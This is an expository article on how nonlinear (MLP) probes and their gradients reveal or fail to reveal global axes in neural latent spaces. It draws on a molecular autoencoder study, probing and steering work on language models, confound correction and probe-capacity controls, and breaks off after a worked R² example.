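# Nonlinear probes and their gradients: what local directions show about how a latent space encodes a property

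## Probes, gradients and concept axes

A probe is a small predictor trained to read a chosen property from a neural network's internal vectors while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe, the simplest kind, gives one direction in the space of these vectors, which people often treat as *the* direction of the property. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe, which has one or more hidden layers of nonlinear units, often predicts better, but it gives no single direction because its gradient can change from point to point. Researchers use this gradient to edit the network's internal vectors, and sometimes to describe how the network encodes the property. How well the gradient supports either use depends on a few distinctions that are easiest to explain with linear probes.

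### Latent vectors and probes

*Molecules Meet Language* (Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues, 2026) studies a generative model of molecules. An encoder turns a molecule into a list of numbers (256 in the paper's main model), and a decoder turns such a list back into a molecule. The list is the molecule's latent vector, or code, z = (z₁, …, z_d), and the space of all such lists is the latent space. A language model has latent spaces too. At each layer it computes a long vector for every word, and these vectors can serve as codes.

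A probe is a predictor used to find out whether a generative model's codes carry information about a property not used to train the model. One such property, y, could be how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than in water, which chemistry software can estimate from the structure. To build the probe, one encodes many molecules, computes y for each, and fits f so that f(z) is close to y, where z is a molecule's code. One then tests f on molecules not used in the fitting.

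The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They fitted a separate linear classifier to the vectors at each layer of several image-recognition networks, and compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without influencing what they measure. In one of the networks, ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output.

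### The gradient of a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

f(z) = w·z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b.

The gradient of f at a point z, written ∇f(z), is a list of d numbers, one for each coordinate. Each number gives the rate at which f rises when that coordinate increases a little and all the others stay put. For the linear probe the calculation is short. Raise z₁ by one unit and the sum grows by w₁, whatever the other coordinates are and wherever z₁ started. The same holds for every coordinate, so

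∇(w·z + b) = w.

The point z has dropped out of the answer. Every molecule gets the same direction.

Moving a code a small step along w, from z to z + εw, changes the prediction from w·z + b to w·(z + εw) + b. The difference is ε(w·w), or ε‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of w. For example, w = (3, 4) has length 5. A step with ε = 0.1 moves the code by (0.3, 0.4) and raises the prediction by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, which equals 0.1 × 5².

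Any step δ with w·δ > 0 raises the prediction, and in a space of 256 dimensions there are 255 independent directions along which the prediction does not change. Among all steps of a given length, the one along w raises the prediction most. This depends on how length is measured, so rescaling the coordinates can change which direction raises the prediction most.

A traversal is a series of steps meant to raise or lower a property. With a linear probe, the traversal follows a straight line, and the prediction changes by the same amount at each step, however far the traversal goes. Elabid and colleagues point out that this is guaranteed only for the probe's prediction, not for the decoded molecule, because the decoder is nonlinear and can turn many different codes into the same molecule.

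The gradient of a nonlinear probe still gives the direction in which the probe's output increases fastest, but only near the point where it is computed. The local direction at that point is the gradient scaled to unit length.

### How gradients became a way of editing

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used linear probes to find directions for named concepts. For "striped", they trained a linear classifier to distinguish a network's internal vectors for pictures of striped things from those for random pictures. They took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and called it a concept activation vector, v. They then measured how fast the network's score for "zebra", h, rises as its internal vector moves along v. This rate is ∇h·v, where ∇h is the gradient of the network's score and the probe supplies only v.

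Others soon began to follow the gradient of the probe itself. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained probes to read from a language model's internal states whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. They then used the probes' gradients to adjust those states while the model processed difficult sentences, which considerably improved its accuracy at matching verbs to subjects. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) built on earlier work with images to turn this idea into a general method for controlling text. Before the language model produces each next word, its internal vectors are shifted a few steps along the gradient of a small attribute model, such as a one-layer sentiment classifier. They warned that, without constraints, such steps soon lead to unrealistic text that only scores well on the classifier,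 so they added terms that keep the output close to what the unmodified model would write.

### Two senses of a global axis

Terms like the "truth direction" of a language model or the "solubility axis" of a molecular model refer to a global axis, a single fixed direction used for every latent point. Such an axis can be used for prediction or editing.

A direction v is a global axis for prediction if the projection v·z of a code z is enough to predict the property y, so that y = g(v·z) for some function g, linear or nonlinear. Two molecules with the same projection on v then have the same value of y, however much their codes otherwise differ. A direction u is a global axis for editing if adding a multiple of u to a code changes the property of the decoded molecule in the same way from any starting point. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park,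 Choe and Veitch (2023) made much the same distinction between measuring a concept in a language model with a linear probe and changing it by adding a vector.

If the decoded property equals w·z + b everywhere in the latent space, including at points the encoder never produces, then w is an axis in both senses. Otherwise, neither sense implies the other, as an example with two latent coordinates can show.

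Suppose that z₂ is an exact copy of z₁ in every code the encoder produces, and that the property of the decoded molecule equals z₁. Then z₂ predicts the property perfectly, and (0, 1) is a global axis for prediction, but adding to z₂ alone does not change the decoded molecule. The probe f(z) = 2z₂ − z₁ is also perfect on every code the encoder produces, because it equals z₁ when z₂ = z₁. Its gradient is (−1, 2), so a step along the gradient raises the prediction but lowers the property.

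For the converse, suppose the decoded property is z₁ + z₂², where z₁ and z₂ vary independently. Adding a fixed amount to z₁ raises the property by the same amount everywhere, so (1, 0) is a global axis for editing. But z₁ alone is not enough to predict the property, since the codes (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same z₁ but property values of 1 and 10. No other single projection is enough either, because codes that share a projection lie on a straight line, and this property is not constant along any straight line. The gradient of the exact predictor, (1, 2z₂), changes direction as z₂ changes. This shows that no single direction is enough for prediction, but it does not rule out a global direction for editing.

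The gap between detecting a concept and steering with it also appears in trained networks. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a family of directions in three language models, adding each one to the models' internal vectors at a strength that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that best detected the concept differed from those that best changed the model's behaviour in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that confining linear probes to directions with a large downstream effect made them much better for steering, while their median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Many directions can therefore predict a concept almost equally well but have very different effects on the model.

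An apparent counterargument is Park and colleagues' proof that the measuring and editing notions can be unified by suitably redefining lengths and angles. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proof applies only to a language model's last layer, just before the model converts its vector into scores for the next word. It therefore doesn't cover the layer Sadeghi and Becker studied, which was slightly less than halfway up the model.

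### Three kinds of claim

Researchers might use a fitted probe and its gradient to support a claim about the predictor, the encoding, or the network's response. These claims are easy to confuse because "this direction increases solubility" could express any of them.

A claim about the predictor concerns only f. It gives the direction in which the prediction rises fastest at a particular code, and the rate of that rise, both of which the gradient provides by definition. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for fitting linear probes to language models and steering with them, shows that such a result can depend very little on the network. It sets the strength of each edit to drive the probe's own probability to about 0.9999 or 0.0001, and it achieves near-perfect control of that probability, which the algebra almost guarantees. Measuring the quality of the generated text required a separate evaluation.

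Claims about the encoding concern what information the latent space holds about the property and how that information is arranged. Alain and Bengio observed that a layer computed from the previous layer cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did, but their linear probes still performed better with depth because the arrangement had improved. Accuracy on held-out data, compared with suitable controls, is the evidence that information is present. Studying its arrangement requires comparing gradients at many points, after first checking whether the data determine those gradients at all. In the example of the copied coordinate, probes with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2) all predict perfectly, and no number of real codes could distinguish between them.

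Fitting a probe does not involve moving the vector, so it does not show how the decoder or the rest of the network would respond if someone did. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the approach. A vector can contain information that later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that some internal features of a model of neutrino detections reliably tracked physical concepts but had no effect on the component that estimates the particle's direction, even when the experimenters amplified them.

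A linear probe can mislead even when its data are good. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, probed a small transformer for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of a simple random process. They could list every possible input of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered the probabilities with a mean squared error of about 0.0001, but interventions along its directions barely changed the network's output.

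Edits with probes have had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues took their success with verbs as evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov discusses this alongside a study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties from a language model's vectors by repeatedly fitting linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. Removing a property that probes could predict accurately did not always reduce the model's performance much. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a language model towards more correct answers, using seven ways of choosing the direction, including the gradient of a probe's score. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions. The evaluations were small, so this is weak evidence against any one method, though it is consistent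 with the mixed results elsewhere.

### Why people turn to MLP probes

The usual argument for nonlinear probes is that a linear probe can miss a property that the codes do contain. Pimentel and colleagues, whose work Belinkov reviews, argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information about a property is there. But Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes also tend to do well on deliberately random labels, which a probe can only memorise, so high accuracy may reflect the probe more than the network.

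However, linear probes fail on some known encodings. Lee and colleagues list language models that place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral, and a recurrent network that stores the position of a word in concentric layers. If y is the distance from the centre in the concentric case, it falls and then rises along any straight line through the centre, so no weighted sum of coordinates can match it. An MLP probe can, and if it fits well, its gradient points outwards from the centre, in a different direction at each point around the circle.

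Local directions are also attractive for editing because each code gets a direction suited to its position. They can be found even for properties that a linear probe hardly detects, as some were in the molecular model. The drawback is that no single vector can be reused across codes. Elabid and colleagues treat the gradient of an MLP probe as a "steering hypothesis", to be tested by decoding the edited code and measuring the resulting molecule.

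## Why an MLP probe has no single direction

The gradient of an MLP probe varies from code to code because different codes activate different hidden units. Most MLP probes therefore have no single direction. Some nonlinear functions still have a single axis, and an exact condition determines which ones do.

*Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the linear separability assumed by Kim and colleagues' concept vectors does not hold in general. It extends their method to nonlinear concepts by replacing the fixed vector with the gradient of a concept function, which can vary from point to point.

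### The gradient of a ReLU probe

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so relu(t) = max(0, t). A probe with one hidden layer of such units has the form

f(z) = a·relu(Wz + b) + c.

The matrix W has one row, w_k, for each hidden unit. Unit k computes w_k·z + b_k, applies the ReLU, multiplies the result by a_k, and adds it to the output.

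The gradient is easiest to find one unit at a time. If w_k·z + b_k is positive, the unit is active and contributes a_k(w_k·z + b_k). This is a linear function of z, with gradient a_k w_k. If w_k·z + b_k is negative, the unit contributes zero, and still does after a small enough change in z, so its gradient is zero too. The gradient of the whole probe is therefore the sum of a_k w_k over the active units, or in matrix form

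∇f(z) = Wᵀ D(z) a,

where D(z) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The code z enters this formula only through D(z). A second hidden layer brings a second matrix of this kind, and the gradient becomes W₁ᵀ D₁(z) W₂ᵀ D₂(z) a.

For example, the probe f(z) = relu(z₁) + relu(z₂) has two hidden units, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the code (1, −1), only the first unit is active, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (−1, 1), only the second is active, and the gradient is (0, 1). At (1, 1), both are active, and the gradient is (1, 1). At (−1, −1), neither is active, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Elabid and colleagues divide each gradient by its length plus a small constant, which avoids division by zero but does not move a code whose gradient is zero.

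The gradients at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are perpendicular. Raising z₁ a little increases the prediction at (1, −1) but does not change it at (−1, 1). If the two coordinates vary independently and symmetrically around zero, a linear probe fitted to this function has the gradient (½, ½) everywhere. This is the average of the four gradients above, but only one of them points in the same direction.

### Regions and borders

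Codes with the same pattern of active units form a region, and the probe is exactly linear within it. In the example, the regions are the four quadrants of the plane. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) describes the general case, in which a ReLU network divides its input space into such regions and its gradient is discontinuous exactly on their borders. Two neighbouring patterns can occasionally give the same linear function, which can happen when some inputs switch off an entire layer (*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, 2019).

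The border of unit k is the set of codes where w_k·z + b_k = 0, which is flat and perpendicular to w_k. Crossing it abruptly adds a_k w_k to the gradient or removes it, while the prediction stays continuous. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) illustrates this with a network trained to approximate a sine curve. The network's output consists of straight pieces, and its slope can jump where two pieces meet. Two nearly identical codes on opposite sides of a border in a probe can therefore have different local directions.

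The number of regions can be enormous. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) steers language models with a probe that has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each. A single layer of that size has 2²⁵⁶ possible on/off patterns, or about 10⁷⁷. If the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, every pattern occurs somewhere in the latent space. Almost all regions contain no training data.

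The gradient can also change direction in probes without ReLUs. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, use a quadratic probe, f(z) = zᵀQz + w·z + b, where Q is a symmetric matrix. Its gradient, 2Qz + w, changes smoothly with the code z, so no single vector describes an edit that follows it. A fixed matrix and a fixed vector are enough to describe the edit, which lets Zhu and Khalili build it into the network's weights in advance. They prove that, among smooth probes, only those of degree two or less allow this.

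### When all the gradients share one line

Suppose f is differentiable on a convex region, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Then all the gradients of f are multiples of one fixed vector v if and only if f(z) = g(v·z) for some function g. Statisticians call such an f a single-index function. It is also called a ridge function, a name that goes back to Logan and Shepp's work on computer tomography in the 1970s, according to *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010).

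The chain rule gives one half of the proof. If f(z) = g(v·z), then ∇f(z) = g′(v·z)v, which is a multiple of v at every z.

For the other half, assume that every gradient is a multiple of v, and take two points x and y in the region with v·x = v·y. The segment from x to y lies inside the region because the region is convex. As a point moves along the segment from x to y, f changes at the rate ∇f·(y − x). At each point ∇f = mv for some number m, so this rate is m(v·y − v·x) = 0. So f is constant along the segment, and f(x) = f(y). Since this holds for any two points with the same projection on v, f depends only on that projection.

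The argument needs an extra step for a ReLU probe, because the gradient does not exist on the borders and the segment might run along one. Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2023) show in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* that f can take only finitely many values along the segment. Since f is continuous, it must be constant there.

This condition is hard for a ReLU probe to meet. Crossing the border of unit k changes the gradient by a_k w_k. If the gradients on both sides are multiples of v, so is their difference, and w_k must be parallel to v. The same holds for every unit whose border passes through the region, unless other units with the same border cancel its effect. Training from random initial weights will hardly ever align hundreds of units exactly, so the practical question is how close the gradients are to parallel.

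The probe's gradients can change direction between inputs even if the property itself varies along a single axis. Parkinson and colleagues give datasets generated by a single-index function, which varies along only one axis, for which the one-hidden-layer ReLU network that fits the data with the smallest weights is not single-index. The fitted function came much closer to having one axis when they added linear layers before the ReLUs and penalised large weights. The extra layers affect only which functions training favours, since the network can represent the same functions without them.

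Convexity matters in practice because people often inspect gradients only at real codes, which may form separate clusters. Let f(z) = z₁ + 5 relu(z₂ + 1) − 5 relu(z₂), and suppose z₂ is below −1 in one cluster and above 0 in the other. The gradient is (1, 0) at every code, but f equals z₁ in the lower cluster and z₁ + 5 in the upper one, so z₁ alone does not determine f. The gradient changes to (1, 5) only in the gap between the clusters, where there are no codes.

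A perfect fit by a single-index function is not good evidence that the property has one axis, because Parkinson and colleagues prove that a single-index ReLU network can fit any finite dataset of distinct points. Almost any direction gives the points distinct projections, and g can then zigzag through the required values, though the resulting function may be very erratic. They took 32 samples from relu(z₁) − relu(z₂), which depends on two directions, and estimated the simplest single-index function that fits them. With every hidden weight vector scaled to length one, the absolute values of its output weights summed to about 287.5, compared with 2 for the original function.

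Even when the gradients share a line, the multiplier g′(v·z) can change sign. For f(z) = z₁², the gradient is (2z₁, 0), which points right when z₁ is positive and left when it is negative. z₁ is a global axis for prediction, but no single direction increases f everywhere. The sign of v is also arbitrary, since one can reverse v and adjust g to compensate. *Linear regression estimation in non-linear single index models* (2016) describes a convention that fixes the sign by making the first non-zero component of v positive. The convention is unnecessary if one assumes that g is monotone (always rising, say).

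### Four forms of nonlinearity

A property may therefore still have an axis even if a linear probe predicts it poorly. The four simple functions below are all nonlinear, but their gradients behave differently.

| Form | Example | Gradient | One shared line? | One direction of increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent scale along one axis | exp(z₁) | (exp(z₁), 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Reversal along one axis | z₁² | (2z₁, 0) | Yes | No |
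| Interaction of two axes | z₁z₂ | (z₂, z₁) | No | No |
| Closed region | 1 − z₁² − z₂² | (−2z₁, −2z₂) | No | No |

If an MLP probe's prediction is an increasing but nonlinear function of a single linear projection of the code, its gradient changes in length but not in direction. Moving along that direction raises the prediction from any code, though equal steps don't raise it by equal amounts. An MLP probe can therefore outperform a linear one even if its gradient points the same way everywhere.

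If the gradient reverses along an axis, the direction that increases the property depends on where the code lies on that axis. For example, a score that favoured medium-sized molecules would rise and then fall along an axis of molecular size. Small molecules would have to become larger to improve their score, and large ones would have to become smaller.

In an interaction, the effect of one coordinate depends on another. For example, raising z₁ increases z₁z₂ when z₂ is positive and decreases it when z₂ is negative. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) tested probes that add linear terms to a product of two projections, on a task about agreement between tokens (the units of text a language model processes). They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Across several sizes of the Pythia language model,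 the product probes scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes.

Whether a property needs two axes can depend on which codes one considers. XOR, the textbook interaction, equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. On the four possible inputs, it is the same as relu(s) − 2 relu(s − 1), where s = z₁ + z₂. This is a single-index function that reverses at s = 1. It has three linear regions, as does the two-unit XOR network in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). But no single axis is enough if the codes fill the whole square between the four inputs and the property is z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, which agrees with XOR at the corners.

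For some molecular properties, such as the number of spiro atoms (single atoms that join two rings), Elabid and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy of MLP probes to nonlinear combinations of latent features rather than a stable global axis. Linear probes almost fail on the spiro atom count, while MLP probes do much better. But a reversal along one axis could produce the same difference in accuracy. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to compare the gradients at different molecules.

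In the closed-region example, f is positive inside a disc of radius 1 and negative outside it. As with the concentric layers, the local directions include every angle, but here they point inwards. A similar shape arises when the codes with a property cluster tightly and the codes without it spread out around them.

Zhu and Khalili's analysis makes this precise for classes that follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean codes of the classes with and without the property, and let the covariance matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how each class spreads. The gradient of the optimal quadratic probe is then

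Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − z) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − z),

which combines a pull towards one mean with a push away from the other. If the two classes spread in the same way, the terms in z cancel and leave one constant direction, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). Suppose instead that both classes are centred on the origin, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate for the class with the property and 4 for the other. The gradient is −z + z/4 = −¾z, which points inwards everywhere. The common method of subtracting one class mean from the other would give no direction at all.

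Real properties can mix these forms or fit none of them. The earlier example, relu(z₁) + relu(z₂), bends along two axes. Its variables don't interact, since the effect of z₁ never depends on z₂, but its gradient still changes direction.

### Choosing which output to differentiate

A probe for a yes-or-no property usually computes a logit ℓ(z), which can be any real number, and converts it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). By the chain rule,

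∇p = p(1 − p)∇ℓ.

The factor p(1 − p) is always positive, so the gradients of the probability and the logit point in the same direction at every code, but their lengths can differ greatly. The factor is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only about 0.0025 at a logit of 6 or −6. If each editing step is proportional to the gradient of p, the codes that the probe most confidently classifies as lacking the property will barely move. Using the gradient of the logit avoids this shrinkage, and scaling both gradients to length one makes them identical. The choice also matters when averaging gradients over many codes, because the gradient of p gives most weight to codes near the decision boundary.

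Another option is to differentiate log p, whose gradient is (1 − p)∇ℓ. The factor 1 − p is close to 1 when the probe is confident that the property is absent and close to 0 when it is confident that the property is present. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) suggest log p as an alternative when using gradients to explain image classifiers. In their preliminary tests, however, it rarely gave noticeably different results from p.

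When a probe has several classes, the direction can also depend on which output is differentiated. The probe computes a logit ℓ_k for each class, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = e^(ℓ_k) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j). Adding the same function q(z) to every logit adds ∇q to each logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gradient of a single logit can therefore change arbitrarily without affecting the training loss, as *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out. The gradient of the difference between two logits stays the same, because q cancels.

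The direction also depends on which classes are contrasted. Suppose at some code the logits of classes A, B and C have gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The direction that favours A over B is (1, −1), while the direction that favours A over C is (2, 0). *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses a pairwise difference of this kind to explain why an image classifier prefers one class to another. Subtracting the mean of the B and C logits from A's logit gives a third direction, (1.5, −0.5).

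The gradient of A's probability combines the pairwise contrasts, giving more weight to the more probable rivals:

∇p_A = p_A Σ_k p_k(∇ℓ_A − ∇ℓ_k).

If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the formula gives (0.18, −0.14), which points closer to the contrast with B than to the contrast with C. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding result for heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) proposes subtracting either the mean of the rival logits or their log-sum-exp, log Σ e^(ℓ_k), from A's logit. Subtracting the log-sum-exp gives the log-odds of A against all its rivals together, so the gradient has the same direction as that of p_A.

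Oozeer and colleagues' method lets the user choose both sides of the contrast. Their classes are conversational tones or debating styles, and each step follows the gradient of the mean logit of the wanted classes minus the mean logit of the unwanted ones. If each side has at least one class, any function added to all the logits cancels. But the algorithm also accepts wanted classes alone. The added function then doesn't cancel, so the direction includes a part that the training loss does not constrain. Subtracting the mean of the remaining logits would remove that part.

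## Comparing a linear probe with an MLP probe

Before using an MLP probe's gradient, one should check that the MLP predicts the property better than a linear probe does. This means fitting both probes to the same frozen codes, with the same training and validation data, and scoring them on the same held-out data. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of y).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. The R² gap is the MLP probe's R² minus the linear probe's.

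Researchers often infer a lot from the performance gap between linear and MLP probes. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) uses it to measure how nonlinear an encoding is. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats a similar gap in accuracy as a sign that steering is unlikely to work. Elabid and colleagues' study of molecules shows how much the gap can reveal and where the inference fails.

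### The molecular study

Elabid and colleagues trained three versions of a variational autoencoder on data from 794,403 molecules, without using any chemical properties. A variational autoencoder is an encoder and decoder trained to reproduce their input while keeping the codes close to a Gaussian distribution. The molecules were written in SELFIES, a text notation designed so that any string decodes to a valid molecule. The main version has a Transformer decoder that writes the string one token at a time.

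They then froze the network and used the chemistry toolkit RDKit to compute 15 descriptors of each molecule. For each descriptor, they fitted an ordinary linear regression and an MLP with two hidden layers, holding out a tenth of the molecules for testing. The paper describes the MLP as a ReLU network, but the main model's scores come from a variant that uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so that probe's gradient changes continuously instead of jumping at borders.

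The table gives some of the main model's scores. The corrected scores come from repeating the comparison after removing the effect of simple features of the string.

| Descriptor | Linear R² | MLP R² | Gap | Corrected linear R² | Corrected MLP R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.021 | 0.655 | 0.933 |
| Fraction of saturated carbons | 0.895 | 0.982 | 0.087 | 0.831 | 0.966 |
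| Solubility in fat (cLogP) | 0.797 | 0.934 | 0.137 | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.691 | 0.909 | 0.218 | 0.475 | 0.849 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.292 | 0.462 | 0.778 |
| Drug-likeness (QED) | 0.462 | 0.803 | 0.341 | 0.391 | 0.771 |
| Spiro atoms | 0.088 | 0.628 | 0.540 | 0.073 | 0.608 |
| Bridgehead atoms (where bridged rings meet) | 0.152 | 0.785 | 0.633 | 0.121 | 0.771 |

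Elabid and colleagues also tested the linear directions by decoding. They moved the codes of 50 molecules along the linear probe's direction in 100 steps, decoded every point and recomputed the descriptor with RDKit. The median rose steadily for six descriptors: the first three in the table, plus polar surface area, the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors and an index of structural complexity. The mean R² gap was 0.061 for these six and 0.360 for the last five in the table, which the paper calls nonlinear.

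This contrast is limited evidence about steering because the paper lists decoded traversals for only nine descriptors, and none of the five with large gaps is among them. The study therefore doesn't show that linear steering fails for those five or that nonlinear steering works for them. The paper defines a traversal that follows the MLP's gradient, recomputing the direction after each step, but it reports no decoded results from one and leaves such methods to future work.

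A linear probe's score also doesn't determine how a traversal will behave. Linear probes predicted the fraction of saturated carbons with the same R² of 0.78 in the two simpler versions of the model. During traversals, decoded molecules in one version often stayed the same over many steps and then changed abruptly, while in the other the fraction rose quickly and then levelled off.

The two published means also don't match the paper's main scores. Subtracting the linear scores from the MLP scores gives means of 0.091 and 0.405. The published means are much closer to 0.058 and 0.358, the average gaps over ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression beat ordinary regression on every descriptor in the comparison, by as much as 0.073 for rotatable bonds. A penalty should hardly matter with 256 weights and about 635,000 training molecules, so the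 two sets of linear scores probably differ in some other way as well. The contrast between the groups holds with either baseline, but the choice of linear probe can noticeably change the size of a gap.

### Correcting for confounds

A probe can predict some descriptors from superficial features of the string. The number of heavy atoms, for instance, has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the string's length. Elabid and colleagues measured four such confounds: string length, number of branch tokens, number of ring tokens, and token entropy, a measure of the tokens' variety. In a procedure called residualisation, they predicted each descriptor from these four with ridge regression, subtracted the prediction, and fitted both probes to what was left.

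The correction barely changed the scores for spiro and bridgehead atoms, so a linear effect of these four confounds cannot explain their large gaps. For most other descriptors the gap grew. This may suggest that the correction uncovered more nonlinear structure, but the definition of R² is enough to explain it. If a probe can read the confounds from the codes almost perfectly, it can predict the remainder about as accurately as it predicted the original descriptor. Its squared error stays the same while the variance shrinks. Writing R²_C for the score of the confounds alone,

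1 − R²_corrected = (1 − R²) / (1 − R²_C).

The correction therefore divides the gap by 1 − R²_C. For solubility in fat, R²_C is 0.361, so the original gap of 0.137 should grow to 0.215, which matches the gap between the corrected scores.

Because the correction is linear, it can miss nonlinear effects of the confounds. Suppose a descriptor equals L², where L is the string's length minus the average length, distributed symmetrically around zero. A linear regression on L explains none of the descriptor's variance, so the remainder still depends entirely on length. If the codes store L along one direction, a linear probe scores 0 on this remainder and a good MLP scores close to 1. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* suggests polynomial terms or a more flexible model of the confounds, but warns that a model that is too flexible can overfit and remove real signal too.

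Removing confounds from the codes instead of the descriptor carries a different risk. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found that regressing a confound out of each input feature can leak information about the confound into the features, where nonlinear models can use it. In one test they used the target itself as the confound. After the regression, the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98, and it still reached 0.99 when they first shuffled the features to destroy any real signal. Elabid and colleagues avoid this problem because they do not alter the codes.

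### Controlling for the probe's capacity

The molecular model reconstructs 97.8% of held-out strings exactly, so decoding a code and running RDKit on the result would predict almost any descriptor very well. A large enough probe could in principle learn to do the same. The MLP's score therefore measures how well a network of that size can learn to extract the descriptor from the codes.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used random labels to measure how much the probe itself contributes to accuracy. Each word in the vocabulary was assigned a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. On real parts of speech, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate and an MLP 97.3%. On the random labels, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The MLP's tiny advantage on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity. Cutting its hidden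 layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on random labels to 80.6%, but lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 percentage points. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes' capacity, did not help.

Such controls can change conclusions. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), most of the MLP probes that had learned something from their training data turned out to have memorised it. But a probe that does poorly on random labels is not clearly a better probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that there is no good reason to penalise memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the network was random, so this control does not measure the probe's capacity alone.

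Random labels also work differently for molecules because, unlike words, molecules generally do not recur in the test data. Even a very large probe trained on shuffled descriptors should therefore score about zero on new molecules, and Elabid and colleagues found this with their linear probes. The test helps rule out errors in the procedure, but it would be a poor measure of an MLP's capacity. A closer equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's task would assign a random value to each molecular scaffold, the core ring structure that many molecules share.

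Another control is to fit both probes to codes from the same network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang found that an untrained network gave accuracies of 96.3% with a linear probe and 97.1% with an MLP, close to those of the trained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) reports the same check on a different molecular generator. Linear probes predicted every property essentially as well from the untrained network as from the trained one, and for drug-likeness the scores differed by no more than 0.005.

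Elabid and colleagues did not report a control with an untrained encoder. If an untrained encoder produced the same gap for spiro atoms, the gap would probably come from the notation and the architecture rather than from anything the model learned. The control would need several untrained encoders, because scores can vary with the random initialisation. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), scores from two random initialisations differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

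A small gap can also be misleading, since the MLP may have trained badly. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), an MLP did worse than a linear classifier on sparse word-count vectors. The audio study mentioned earlier guards against this by adding kernel ridge regression, a flexible method that does not use gradient-based training.

### A large gap does not rule out a single axis

An example shows that even a gap that survives all these checks does not support Elabid and colleagues' inference that there is no stable global axis.

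Let the coordinates of the code be independent standard normal variables, and let y = 1 when x₁ is greater than 2 and y = 0 otherwise. About 2.3% of codes have y = 1. The other coordinates carry no information about y, so the best linear probe uses x₁ alone. Its R² is the squared covariance of x₁ and y divided by the variance of y (the variance of x₁ is 1). The covariance equals the height of the normal curve at 2, which is 0.0540, and the variance of y is 0.0228 × 0.9772 = 0.0222. This gives

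R² = 0.0540² / 0.0222 ≈ 0.13.

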